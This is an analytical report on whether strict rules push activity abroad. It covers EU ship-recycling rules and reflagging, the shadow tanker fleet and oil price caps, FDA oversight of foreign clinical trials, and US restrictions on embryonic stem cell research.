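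Between 2013 and 2023, 324 ships dropped an EU flag less than a year before being scrapped. From 2019 to 2023, when the EU's list of approved yards applied, 135 EU-flagged ships went to listed yards, while 108 ships that had flown an EU flag within the previous year went to unlisted ones. Those 108 ships were larger on average and made up about two-thirds of the two groups' combined weight. The Regulation still appeared almost completely successful throughout, because nearly every ship that kept its EU flag to the end went to a listed yard.

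Not all of the 324 ships changed flag because of the Regulation. Many did so before the list became compulsory, and ships change flags for other reasons too. But an older EU law on waste exports had already given owners a reason to switch, and the price gap is still a strong sign of motive.

The share of ships going to listed yards, including ships that had recently left an EU flag, also rose from 33% in 2019 to 86% in 2023. The European Commission attributes some of this rise to the addition of Turkish yards to the list and some to owners' concern about what happens to their ships. But the 2023 figure covers only 29 ships, in a period when high freight rates kept many old vessels at sea.

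The officials who drafted the rule expected this. In 2012 the Commission proposed penalising a ship's previous owner if the ship went to an unlisted yard within six months of leaving an EU flag. Some member states objected, and the final law left the penalty out.

Two other rules cover ships that the Regulation misses. Since the end of 2020, every ship that calls at an EU port, whatever its flag, has had to carry an inventory of the hazardous materials on board. The law firm Thommessen explains that the EU's law on waste shipments can also apply to a ship of any flag if the owner decides to scrap it while it is in EU waters, because some courts hold that the ship becomes waste once the owner makes that decision. It is difficult to prove when an owner decided. Norwegian regulators succeeded in a similar case in June 2024, when they fined the shipping company Teekay about $750,000, or $375,000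 a ship, for illegally exporting two ships to India. If those ships were close to the average, exporting them would have been profitable even for an owner certain of being caught.

The approved list has had some effect on the yards. Of Türkiye's 22 yards, 18 have applied to join, and another 27 applications came from India. Fatal accidents at the Turkish yards fell from 7.1 a year in 2010–2018 to 1.7 in 2020–2023, but the yards were also handling fewer ships by then, so the list probably explains only part of the drop. The Hong Kong Convention, a worldwide treaty with weaker standards than the EU's, took effect in June 2025. Its members include Liberia and Panama as well as India, Bangladesh and Pakistan, so it covers many of the flags and yards that owners had used to avoid the EU rule.

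### Insurers and classification societies

Governments also have leverage over shipowners through the private companies whose services ships need. Insurers ask for a classification society's certificates before they cover a ship, and banks ask for both the certificates and the insurance before they lend. Under an international treaty, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance against pollution claims, and member countries must check for it in their ports regardless of the ship's flag. An owner who loses the classification society's certificates can soon lose the insurance, the loan and the right to enter port.

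Twelve mutual insurers, most of them based in Europe, cover roughly 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims for pollution, injury and damage. They share the cost of large claims, so each has reason to care which ships the others insure. About a dozen classification societies dominate the market for inspecting and certifying ships.

Classification societies vary as much as flags do. The Paris MoU counts the detentions for which a society bears some responsibility, for instance because it certified equipment that did not work. Between 2023 and 2025, the Norway-based society DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections (0.14%), while a group of obscure societies listed together as "other" had 35 in 342 (about 10%). Careless surveys may explain part of the difference. Much of the rest probably arises because ships that DNV turns away have to find a less demanding society.

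Western governments used this dependence against Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. From December 2022 the G7 countries and the EU allowed their insurers, banks and shipping companies to handle seaborne Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. In 2025 the EU and Britain lowered the limit to $47.60. The limit applied even when the tanker, seller and buyer were all outside these governments' jurisdiction, as long as the trade used a Western service.

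### The shadow fleet

Traders bought old tankers through shell companies, insured them in Russia or with little-known firms elsewhere, and moved them to registers that made few checks. This "shadow fleet" carries Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil. The Commission's evaluation cites a 2024 figure of 600 tankers for the Russian trade alone, and broader counts exceed 1,000. Counts differ because analysts disagree about whether to include tankers that carry sanctioned oil only occasionally.

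The shadow fleet uses old ships that would otherwise be scrapped. Strong demand for these ships, partly due to sanctions on Russian oil, helped bring ship recycling to its lowest level in about 20 years.

Port inspectors seldom see shadow tankers. A tanker can load at a Russian Baltic port, pass Denmark and unload in India without calling at a port in any active member state of the Paris MoU. The organisation warns that such ships may be substandard and that its inspection system does not cover them. States have much weaker powers over a ship passing their coast than over one in their ports. The *Prestige* was on a similar voyage, from the Baltic to Asia, when it broke up off Spain. A mainstream insurer would have the money to pay for a spill, but outsiders cannot be sure that a shadow tanker's insurer would.

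Some of these ships have no valid flag. They claim to be on a register that has removed them, or show certificates from one that never admitted them. In May 2026 the Paris MoU's governing committee discussed the growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates and decided to write guidance for inspectors, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026). The guidance will help only with ships that come into port.

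Governments have responded by blacklisting individual ships. By December 2025 the EU had barred nearly 600 from its ports and from European services such as insurance. A listing makes a tanker harder to insure, sell and use, but it does not stop a ship that has already given up European ports and insurers. Several northern European countries began in late 2024 to ask passing tankers for proof of insurance, but acting on the answers is risky. When Estonia tried to stop the *Jaguar*, a tanker with no valid flag, in May 2025, Russia sent a fighter jet and the ship sailed on.

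Sailing without a valid flag is also risky, because any country's navy may board a stateless ship to check its nationality. In December 2025 American forces began chasing the tanker *Bella 1*, which they said was flying a false flag. During the chase its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and the ship joined Russia's register under the name *Marinera*. The Americans rejected the change and seized the ship in the North Atlantic in January 2026.

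## Did moving clinical trials abroad lower the standards behind new medicines?

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, mainly through clinical trials, which test it on people. The company can run those trials almost anywhere. The FDA has little say over how a foreign trial is run, but it can refuse to approve the drug, much as a port authority can refuse entry to a foreign ship.

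### Testing abroad without American permission

A trial in the United States begins with an Investigational New Drug application, or IND. Federal law keeps unapproved drugs out of interstate commerce, and an IND exempts a drug from that ban so a company can test it. The company sends the FDA its trial plan, the qualifications of the doctors involved and its measures to protect participants. The FDA then has 30 days to stop the trial if the risks look unreasonable. A trial held entirely in other countries involves no interstate commerce, so it needs no IND.

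The FDA regains some control when the company wants to use the results. Under 21 CFR 312.120, a foreign trial run without an IND counts as evidence only if it was well designed, followed good clinical practice and is open to FDA inspection. Good clinical practice is a standard for running and recording trials so that the results are credible and the participants are safe. An independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts and keep reviewing it, and participants must freely consent. The FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008), which set the current conditions, lists eleven kinds of information the company must supply, including how it obtained consent and what it offered people for taking part. If a trial doesn't meet these conditions, the FDA doesn't count it towards approval but still checks the data for safety problems.

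This approach makes market access depend on how the trial was run, and it has the same weakness as the border check on solvent from an unsealed reactor. Inspecting a pill can't reveal whether the trial participants gave their consent, so the FDA has to trust documents or visit the site.

### What the 2010 audit found

The fullest count of foreign trials comes from *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. It covered drugs and biologics (products such as vaccines) that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the 121 applications with usable records, 97 (80%) included at least one foreign trial site, and ten relied on foreign data alone. The FDA could not find the files for another eight applications.

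| | Drugs | Biologics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 92,859 | 206,842 | 299,701 |
| Share of participants abroad | 57% | 87% | 78% |
| Trial sites | 11,227 | 717 | 11,944 |
| Share of sites abroad | 55% | 50% | 54% |

A few very large trials of biologics inflate the foreign share of participants for drugs and biologics combined. One trial in Sweden enrolled almost 83,000 people, and without it the share falls from 78% to about 69%. The 57% for drugs alone better reflects a typical application.

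These figures don't measure how many trials companies moved abroad to escape regulation. Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites and 58% of the foreign participants, and its rules for trials were not obviously weaker than American ones. Central and South America had 7% of the foreign sites but 26% of the foreign participants. Companies also test abroad to recruit patients faster, pay less, or satisfy a country that wants local trials before it approves a drug.

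According to the audit, the FDA inspected only 102 of 5,459 American sites (1.9%) and 45 of 6,485 foreign ones (0.7%). It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which had 13,628 participants. An inspection cost about $40,000 in the US or abroad, but inspectors sent abroad generally had one week, including travel, and often needed visas and translators. For sites that were not inspected, FDA reviewers relied mainly on the companies' assurances that they had followed good clinical practice.

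Inspectors probably checked a larger share of the data than these rates suggest, because they favoured sites with many participants. They seldom visited American sites either. But the FDA had reviewed the plans for American trials before they began, whereas it did not know that some early foreign trials were happening.

Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the audit confirmed his worst fears. In *Foreign Clinical Trials for U.S. Drugs Present Significant Threat to Test Subjects* (2010), he argued that people in many countries had weaker protection than Americans and that the data were also at risk. But the auditors counted sites and inspections rather than injuries or false results, so their finding that the FDA checked little does not show that the trials were worse.

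Oversight does not seem to have caught up since. *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (Bollyky, 2026), testimony to Congress by a health policy scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a study of 2,732 FDA inspections between 2016 and mid-2023, only 20 of which took place in China. The FDA's clinical research inspections of all kinds fell from 976 in fiscal 2017 to 537 in 2022, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, though the pandemic accounts for part of that drop.

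### Pfizer in Kano

In early 1996 a meningitis epidemic was killing thousands of people in northern Nigeria. The American drug company Pfizer sent a team to a hospital in Kano to test Trovan, a new antibiotic, on 200 sick children. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, an established treatment. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group.

Families later said Pfizer had not told them that the treatment was experimental or that Médecins Sans Frontières was offering proven treatment for free at the same hospital. They also accused the company of giving the comparison group too little ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better. Pfizer replied that the Nigerian government had approved the trial, that parents had consented orally and that Trovan had saved lives. But the hospital's medical director said the letter recording ethics approval was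 backdated and the hospital had no ethics committee at the time of the trial.

Meningitis itself kills and disables children, and almost the same number died in each group, so the trial does not establish that Trovan caused the harm. The complaint about consent does not depend on how many children died.

The families sued in New York in 2001 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. A judge dismissed the case. In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer* (2009), a federal appeals court revived it by two votes to one, holding that international law prohibits medical experiments on people without their consent. Later that year, Pfizer agreed to pay $75 million to settle claims by the state of Kano, without admitting wrongdoing. It settled with the families in 2011, so no court decided whether their account was true. A similar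 suit would be harder to bring today, because in 2013 the Supreme Court sharply limited use of the statute for conduct abroad.

The FDA approved Trovan for adults in 1997 but never for children, and it restricted the drug two years later after reports of liver failure. The approval process therefore protected American children from a poorly supported use of the drug, but it did not protect the children in Kano, whose families needed a decade of litigation to obtain compensation.

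### India's boom and reversal

Before 2005, foreign companies could generally run a phase of testing in India only after completing it elsewhere. New rules that year let Indian hospitals join large international trials from the start. India also offered low costs, English-speaking doctors and many patients who had never taken competing drugs. By 2010 its regulator was approving about 500 trials a year.

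India's supervision of clinical trials did not keep pace with their growth. In 2009 the American non-profit PATH began a project that gave a cervical cancer vaccine to more than 20,000 girls in two Indian states. Seven girls died. Investigators judged the deaths unrelated to the vaccine, but they found that hostel wardens had signed many of the consent forms in place of parents. Campaigners took the wider problem of poor trial supervision to India's Supreme Court. In 2013 the government told the court that 2,644 people had died during trials between 2005 and 2012, and attributed 80 of the deaths to the trials. The larger figure is weak evidence about safety, since many participants were already gravely ill.

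That year India required companies to compensate people injured in trials, ethics committees to register with the regulator, and researchers to film participants giving consent. The court also held up 162 trials that the regulator had approved. New approvals fell to roughly a fifth of their 2010 level, and the US National Institutes of Health suspended about 40 trials in the country. The new rules were not the only cause of the decline, because approvals had already halved by 2012 as public criticism grew and the regulator became more cautious.

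India then relaxed some of these requirements. It limited the filming of consent mainly to vulnerable participants in trials of new compounds, dropped a cap on how many trials one doctor could run, and in 2019 set deadlines for its own decisions. It kept the rules on compensation and the registration of ethics committees. Standards were therefore partly eroded in a host country, which could lose trials to its rivals much as a strict ship register loses ships.

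### Dropping the Declaration of Helsinki

In October 2008, the FDA changed its standard for foreign trials run without an investigational new drug application (IND). These trials previously had to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles that the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964, or the host country's law if that protected participants better. The new rule required them to follow good clinical practice instead.

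The FDA already accepted foreign data of this kind before the 2008 rule, and one of its conditions was that the trials followed the Declaration of Helsinki. Bollyky mistakenly describes the rule as the change that permitted such data.

Much of the dispute was about two paragraphs the World Medical Association had adopted in 2000. One said researchers should compare a new treatment with the best existing one, and use a placebo only where no proven treatment existed. The other said everyone in a trial should get the best treatment it had identified once the trial was over. Both matter most in poor countries. In 2001, for example, the American company Discovery Laboratories planned to give some premature babies in Latin America a placebo for a dangerous lung condition, although American hospitals routinely treated it with drugs. The company changed its plan after Public Citizen publicised it.

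Health advocates said the change weakened ethical protection, as Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reported. Critics told the FDA that good clinical practice was mostly about procedure and data quality, and that regulators and drug companies from rich countries had written the main guideline on it. They also said the two standards were compatible, so the FDA could require both. Some pointed out that the guideline did not cover conflicts of interest or the duty to publish results.

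The FDA answered that it had never required American trials to follow the Declaration, and that good clinical practice covered consent, ethical review and participants' welfare. It added that the World Medical Association could rewrite the Declaration at any time in ways that conflicted with American law. The FDA thought the paragraph on placebos already conflicted with US law, which sets its own standard for a well-controlled trial. It considered access to treatment after a trial a matter of health policy outside its remit.

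The standard became more detailed about how to run a trial but weaker on what researchers owe participants in poor countries. Even the 1989 version of the Declaration said that every patient in a study, including the comparison group, should be assured of the best proven treatment. The new rule has no such sentence, so the critics have the better case on the wording. The FDA has the better case on enforcement, because good clinical practice creates records that an inspector can check, and the Declaration's wording did not stop Discovery Laboratories from planning a placebo trial.

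It is a poor example of eroding standards, however. The FDA's stated reasons were data quality, newer international standards and possible confusion, not the threat of companies leaving. The rule also applied only to trials that were already abroad.

### Early trials in Australia and China

The FDA now faces more direct pressure over Phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. These trials usually give the drug to a small group of healthy volunteers to check its safety and find a dose. In Australia, a company can start most of them once an ethics committee has approved the trial and the company has notified the national regulator, which does not review the data first. Small companies can also claim back up to 43.5% of their spending through the tax system. American firms may therefore go there for the lighter rule, the money or both.

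According to Bollyky, China's share of the world's new trials rose from about 1% in 2009 to roughly 30% in 2024. Bollyky also estimates that early trials there run three to five times as fast as American ones and cost a third to a half as much. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* gives a higher early share, just under 8% in 2010. Much of the growth comes from Chinese companies testing their own drugs, which they would have done in China anyway.

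China cut its approval times from years to weeks, but it also raised some standards to attract trials. In 2015 its regulator told companies to recheck the data behind 1,622 pending applications, and the companies withdrew most of the applications. In 2017 the regulator joined the international body that writes the guideline on good clinical practice. Foreign companies had little use for data that the FDA would reject, so the American rule probably helped raise Chinese standards. The pattern resembles DeSombre's race to the middle among ship registers.

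Only part of the American disadvantage is due to regulation. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) reports that a Phase 1 trial takes up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. The FDA's formal review takes only 30 days. Companies lose more time before it, because they are unsure what the FDA wants and prepare more data than it needs. They lose more afterwards, while hospitals conduct ethics reviews, negotiate contracts and recruit participants. Some of these delays, such as slow contract negotiations, are not regulatory, so a company that moves abroad to avoid them is not engaging in regulatory arbitrage.

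American reformers, including former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb in May 2025, have nonetheless used the shift to argue for faster rules. In June 2026 the health department launched Operation TrialBlazer, and BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials* quotes Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. criticising a system that "drives too much clinical research overseas". BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) attributes the burst of activity in Washington to competition from Australia, China and other countries.

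The main new scheme is the Expedited IND Pilot, which the FDA (2026) opened on 15 September. It pairs companies with research institutions that help them prepare an application, and lets the FDA comment on each part as it becomes ready. Wicks (2026) explains in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the 30-day review begins only when the whole application arrives, and that the FDA keeps its full authority over the trial.

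| Proposal | Position in late 2026 | Effect on FDA control of early trials |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer guidance on manufacturing data | Under way; could save companies 6 to 12 months | Companies may submit less, but still need an IND |
| Expedited IND Pilot | Open to applicants until 30 October; first INDs due in 2027 | 30-day review and power to stop a trial unchanged |
| Half-price application fee for drugs with a US-based Phase 1 trial | Proposed, from October 2027 | None; it rewards companies for staying |
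| One ethics board for company trials with several sites | Planned; needs a new regulation | FDA review unchanged, but fewer separate ethics reviews |
| Notification scheme like Australia's | Proposed by Bollyky for lower-risk trials | Would replace the usual FDA review for those trials |

Spencer Fane's *Operation Trailblazer Launches to Restore U.S. Leadership to Clinical Trials* gives the estimate of time saved on manufacturing data. The law firm Goodwin describes the fee proposal, and BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reports the need for a new regulation.

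Relocation is one of the stated reasons for these reforms, so they meet part of the test for erosion. But so far the FDA has mainly changed how it advises companies. It still reviews every first trial in the United States and can stop one. A notification scheme would be a much clearer case of erosion, although Bollyky would limit it to well-understood kinds of drugs and still require ethical approval.

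### Refusing the data

The FDA's power over foreign trials depends on its willingness to reject drugs. In February 2022 it asked its outside cancer advisers about sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly. The main trial had enrolled 397 patients, all in China, and found that adding sintilimab to chemotherapy slowed the disease. The advisers voted 14 to 1 that, before approval, the companies should run another trial to show that the results applied to American patients. In March the FDA declined to approve the drug.

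When an application relies only on foreign data, FDA rules require the results to apply to the American population and American medical practice. The sintilimab trial compared the drug with chemotherapy alone, but American patients could already get a similar immunotherapy drug alongside chemotherapy. The trial also measured how long the cancer took to grow rather than how long patients lived, and the companies had not consulted the FDA on the design. Lilly had offered to undercut its rivals' prices, so the FDA's refusal to approve sintilimab may have kept a cheaper drug from American patients.

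The FDA still accepted evidence from Chinese trials after the vote. In April 2025 it approved penpulimab, a drug for a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States. Part of the evidence came from a trial held only in China, and FDA inspectors had visited three of its investigators, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*. The FDA judged whether each set of evidence was good enough for the American patients who would take the drug.

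After three people died in separate gene therapy trials in China, two members of the House of Representatives asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless it had recently audited the trial site. The FDA did not go that far. In September 2026 the heads of its drug, biologics, device and cancer centres published *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), which applies the same standard to US and foreign trials. They warned that the agency may refuse data it cannot verify, including data from sites that deny access to its inspectors, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026) reports.

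The FDA already had the power to refuse under 21 CFR 312.120, as Goodwin points out. It did promise more foreign inspections, including of Phase 1 trials, and more openness about sites that keep inspectors out. A senior official told BioSpace that the agency had already increased the number of inspectors in China and elsewhere. But Bollyky reports that staffing at the FDA's drug centre is 18% below its level at the start of fiscal 2025. The statement will deter companies only if they expect the FDA to find a problem and then reject a drug that patients may want.

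### People the rule reaches late or never

Rules about which trial data the FDA accepts are most effective at protecting its approval decisions. A company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug to American patients, and it stands to lose years of work if its evidence fails. If the FDA checks that evidence properly, running a trial abroad need not lower the standard behind a new medicine, but inspection rates are low, so bad data could still get through.

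Trial participants are in a weaker position because they have already taken the drug by the time the FDA reads the results. If the agency rejects the data, they have run the risk for a trial that may help nobody. The prospect of rejection can make companies more careful with later participants, but rejecting data doesn't compensate anyone or punish anyone for a missing consent form. The host country has to do that, and Nigeria and India both acted after the harm was done.

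The threat of refusal is weakest for early trials. A Phase 1 trial is small, so a company can repeat it for far less than a large final trial. The FDA also never sees many of these trials. By industry estimates, about half of drugs that enter Phase 1 go no further, and roughly nine in ten never win approval. A company that tests a drug abroad, sees it fail and abandons it may never have a reason to tell the FDA about the trial. The rule has even less effect on clinics that sell unapproved treatments directly to patients, because they submit no applications to the FDA.

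## What happened when governments restricted stem cell research and treatment?

Stem cells can copy themselves and turn into more specialised cells, such as blood or muscle. Adult stem cells, found in tissues like bone marrow, produce only a limited range of cell types. Embryonic stem cells can become almost any cell in the body, so scientists hope to use them to replace tissue lost to conditions such as Parkinson's disease. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. The method destroys an embryo a few days old, and governments disagreed about whether to fund or even allow such work.

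Restrictions on stem cell research and treatment might drive scientists and patients abroad. The evidence on scientists is much better, because their publications can be used to trace where they work.

### The American funding rule

Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. Thomson's work was legal because a company, Geron, paid for it. Once a laboratory has the cells, it can keep them dividing as a "line" and share them with others. In 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, decided to support work on lines created without federal money. President George W. Bush's administration suspended that plan in April 2001. On 9 August it announced a narrower one, under which the NIH could fund work only on lines that already existed by that day.

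The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) reported more than 60 existing stem cell lines. Five years later, Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006) reported that only 21 were approved for use. Laboratories had grown all 21 on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments.

The rule limited federal funding and did not ban any research. A scientist with money from a company, a charity or a state government could still create new stem cell lines, unless state law forbade it. Scientists who also held federal grants had to keep this work in a separate laboratory from their federally funded work. Moving abroad was therefore only one of several ways around the rule, and its main attraction was access to another government's grants.

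### Did American research fall behind?

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the rule. They counted the later papers that cited them, reasoning that anyone who built on the early work would cite at least some of it. For comparison they used papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had made the breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, and the rule did not affect RNA interference. In simplified form, the study tracked this ratio:

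relative US output = (US ÷ foreign citations of stem cell papers) ÷ (US ÷ foreign citations of RNA interference papers)

If the ratio falls after 2001, Americans have lost more ground in stem cells than in a similar field.

American stem cell research output was 35 to 40% below what the comparison predicted. The shortfall was about 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002 and 2003, then shrank to 29% over the next four years. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

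The August rule alone probably doesn't explain the first drop. Furman and colleagues assume that a paper appears six months to a year after a project begins, so most papers published in 2001 would have come from projects already under way when Bush announced the rule. They attribute the early fall partly to uncertainty after the 2000 election. The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. When they used other stem cell research instead of RNA interference, the American shortfall appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They rejected that comparison because a scientist who lost funding for embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse or adult ones, so the rule would have affected both groups. Their reason is good, but it means the estimate depends heavily on the comparison with RNA interference.

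Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could raise private money and pay for duplicate laboratories. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number written only by Americans stayed down for longer.

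Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, were more optimistic, concluding that the rule seemed to have caused no lasting loss overall. They searched a large database and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference research and slightly more than in other stem cell research.

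The restrictions changed where American researchers worked and with whom. Five states, including California and Massachusetts, began to support stem cell research in 2005 or 2006. California's voters had approved $3 billion over ten years, though lawsuits delayed most of the money. From about 2007, publications rose quickly in these five states and fell in states that offered no support. State support probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since states that already had strong laboratories had more reason to fund them. State money also could not have started the national recovery, which began in 2004, before any state had awarded a grant.

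Almost 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors. American embryonic stem cell scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. In other stem cell research and RNA interference, the ratio was only 1.5.

### Why the two studies differ

Much of the disagreement is about timing. According to Vakili and colleagues, scientists worldwide published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's breakthrough. A severe American shortfall in those years would barely change the total of 1,847 papers, most of which appeared after the recovery had begun.

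The studies also differ in which papers they count. A paper can cite Thomson without using human embryonic cells, and the database search includes papers that use the cells whether or not they cite the early work. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, note that American performance seems to decline among papers citing Thomson, but not among papers that create or use the cells. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, likewise found that the American contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

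The studies also define success differently. Furman and colleagues ask whether Americans kept the position they held before 2001, allowing for wider trends, while Vakili and colleagues ask whether the American share matched the share in other fields. If the United States had been on course for an unusually large share, an ordinary 34% would still be a loss. Vakili and colleagues also credit a joint paper to every country involved, so an American who sent the restricted part of a project to a partner in Israel would still add to the American count.

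The two results can both be true if the rule set the field back sharply while it was tiny and scientists then found other funding and partners.

### Making new lines

The effect should be strongest for the creation, or "derivation", of new lines. Congress had already barred federal money for derivation, and after August 2001 American scientists could not use federal grants even to study new lines. Moon and Cho sorted 993 papers by subject and classed only 94 as derivation research. The American share of this research was 25% in 1998–2001, 14% in 2002–2005 and 27% in 2006–2008. Over the same years, the American share of papers on turning stem cells into other cell types rose steadily.

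The pattern is what one would expect from the rule, but the numbers are very small. Americans contributed to two derivation papers in the first period and five in the second, so one or two more would have changed the pattern. The evidence on collaboration is a little stronger. Of the 37 American derivation papers over the whole decade, 26 (70%) had foreign co-authors, compared with 37% of the papers on turning stem cells into other cell types. The Americans' foreign partners in derivation research also came from somewhat more permissive countries on average. This is a mild form of displacement, in which a scientist stays in the United States and a colleague abroad does the part that American grants will not cover.

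Companies may have reacted too. Huang and Jong (2014) report in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* that American firms started 26 new cell therapy projects in 2002, while foreign firms started five. In 2005 American firms started ten and foreign firms 24, but American firms led again a year later. Huang and Jong attribute the shift to the funding rule, arguing that companies depend on university research for ideas and expertise. The rule probably doesn't explain the whole swing, because more than a third of the American projects in their sample used the patient's own cells, which cannot be embryonic.

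### Countries that restricted the research itself

Some governments went further than withholding money. Vakili and colleagues class ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, as "constrained". Most of them banned at least some work on human embryonic cells but did not restrict other stem cell research.

| Authors' country | Embryonic stem cell papers | Other stem cell papers | RNA interference papers |
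|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The first two columns of figures cover 1999 to 2010, and the last starts in 1998. Constrained countries produced 11% of the embryonic stem cell papers, well under half their share of other stem cell research. They had the scientists and laboratories to produce more.

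Classifying countries involves judgement. Moon and Cho, for example, count Japan as permissive. Without Japan, the constrained group's share of embryonic stem cell papers falls to about 7% and its share of other stem cell papers to about 19%, so the shortfall is nearly the same.

German law let scientists use only embryonic stem cell lines that foreign laboratories had created before 2002. Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell scientist in Bonn, said in *Follow the Money* (Russo, 2005) that he thought every day about taking his work elsewhere. Working with foreign colleagues was also risky, because German law could hold scientists criminally liable for some work abroad. Germany's share of embryonic stem cell papers was 4%, half its share of other stem cell papers.

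These bans suppressed research at home far more effectively than the American funding rule did, but it is less clear that they pushed it abroad. A German biologist who gave up on embryonic cells could switch to adult ones without leaving Germany. Permissive countries' share would then rise even if no project had moved, because Germany's share would fall. The table also doesn't show how much research permissive governments, such as those of Singapore and Israel, would have funded anyway. Some of these governments saw an opportunity, and people working in the field in China, India and Brazil told one researcher that American reluctance gave them a real chance to distinguish themselves.

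### The exodus that did not come

In July 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, announced that he was moving to Cambridge, England. He said he wanted to continue his research "with public support". Britain had just passed some of the most permissive rules in the world, and its Medical Research Council had rushed through a grant for him. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) quoted American scientists who feared others would follow. One scientist had already moved from Harvard to Oxford.

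Pedersen announced his move more than three weeks before Bush's rule existed, so his case cannot show the rule's effects, even though he became the standard example of the harm it did. He had suspended his privately funded work on campus in April, and he gave political uncertainty as a main reason for leaving. His case is decent evidence that uncertainty about a rule can lead a scientist to leave.

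To find out whether others were following, Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists in late 2005, and soon afterwards more than 1,000 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer from abroad in the past year, according to extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). But they were also more likely to have received offers at home. Of all the offers that stem cell scientists reported, 34% were in California, compared with 11% for the other group.

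BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* pointed out that scientists who receive job offers don't necessarily move. Levine cautioned that his respondents had reported too few foreign offers for firm conclusions. Stem cell research was also a fashionable new field, so universities might have tried to recruit its scientists under any policy.

Levine found that about 34% of stem cell laboratory heads thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% in other fields. Those working on stem cells in states with restrictive laws were the most inclined to leave. In *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences of U.S. Stem Cell Scientists*, Levine (2007) asked scientists to name their three favourite states. Permissive states made up 66% of the answers from those working with human embryonic cells or expecting to, compared with 32%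 from other biomedical scientists. When laboratory heads chose the most important influence on a move, 37% picked the strength of the local network of collaborators and only 15% picked state funding.

Among junior stem cell scientists, 21% named another country as their preferred destination, compared with 7% in other fields. Many of them had been born and trained abroad, so Levine thought this reflected who worked in the field more than it reflected American policy. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* later found similar evidence: among American scientists, China appealed mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

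The addresses on scientists' papers give a rough record of their moves. They show a brief rise in departures from the United States in 2003, but it soon reversed and was too small to be sure of in the main comparison. After California's vote in 2004, embryonic stem cell scientists became more likely to move there and less likely to leave. Scientists who moved for policy reasons could mostly find what they needed in another state, without learning a new grant system or moving their families abroad.

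The federal rule stayed in place through the years when people worried most about an exodus. Congress voted to relax it in 2006, but Bush vetoed the bill. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, allowing grants for research on newer lines, although Congress still barred federal money for creating them. In his speech that day he warned that when government fails to invest, "some of our best scientists leave for other countries". Relocation was one of his stated reasons, which meets part of the test for erosion. But the measured displacement was slight, and Obama had other reasons, including medical hopes and a campaign promise. The change of president probably explains the decision better than any movement of scientists.

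### Patients who cross the border

A drug company that tests abroad still needs FDA approval before it can sell to Americans, but a clinic in Mexico can inject cells into an American visitor without it. The patient flies home already treated, so the FDA has no product to keep off the US market.

American doctors can remove a patient's own cells or tissue and put them back without FDA approval if they barely alter them and the cells or tissue do the same job in their new place. If a laboratory grows the cells in culture for days or weeks, the FDA treats them as a drug that needs full approval.

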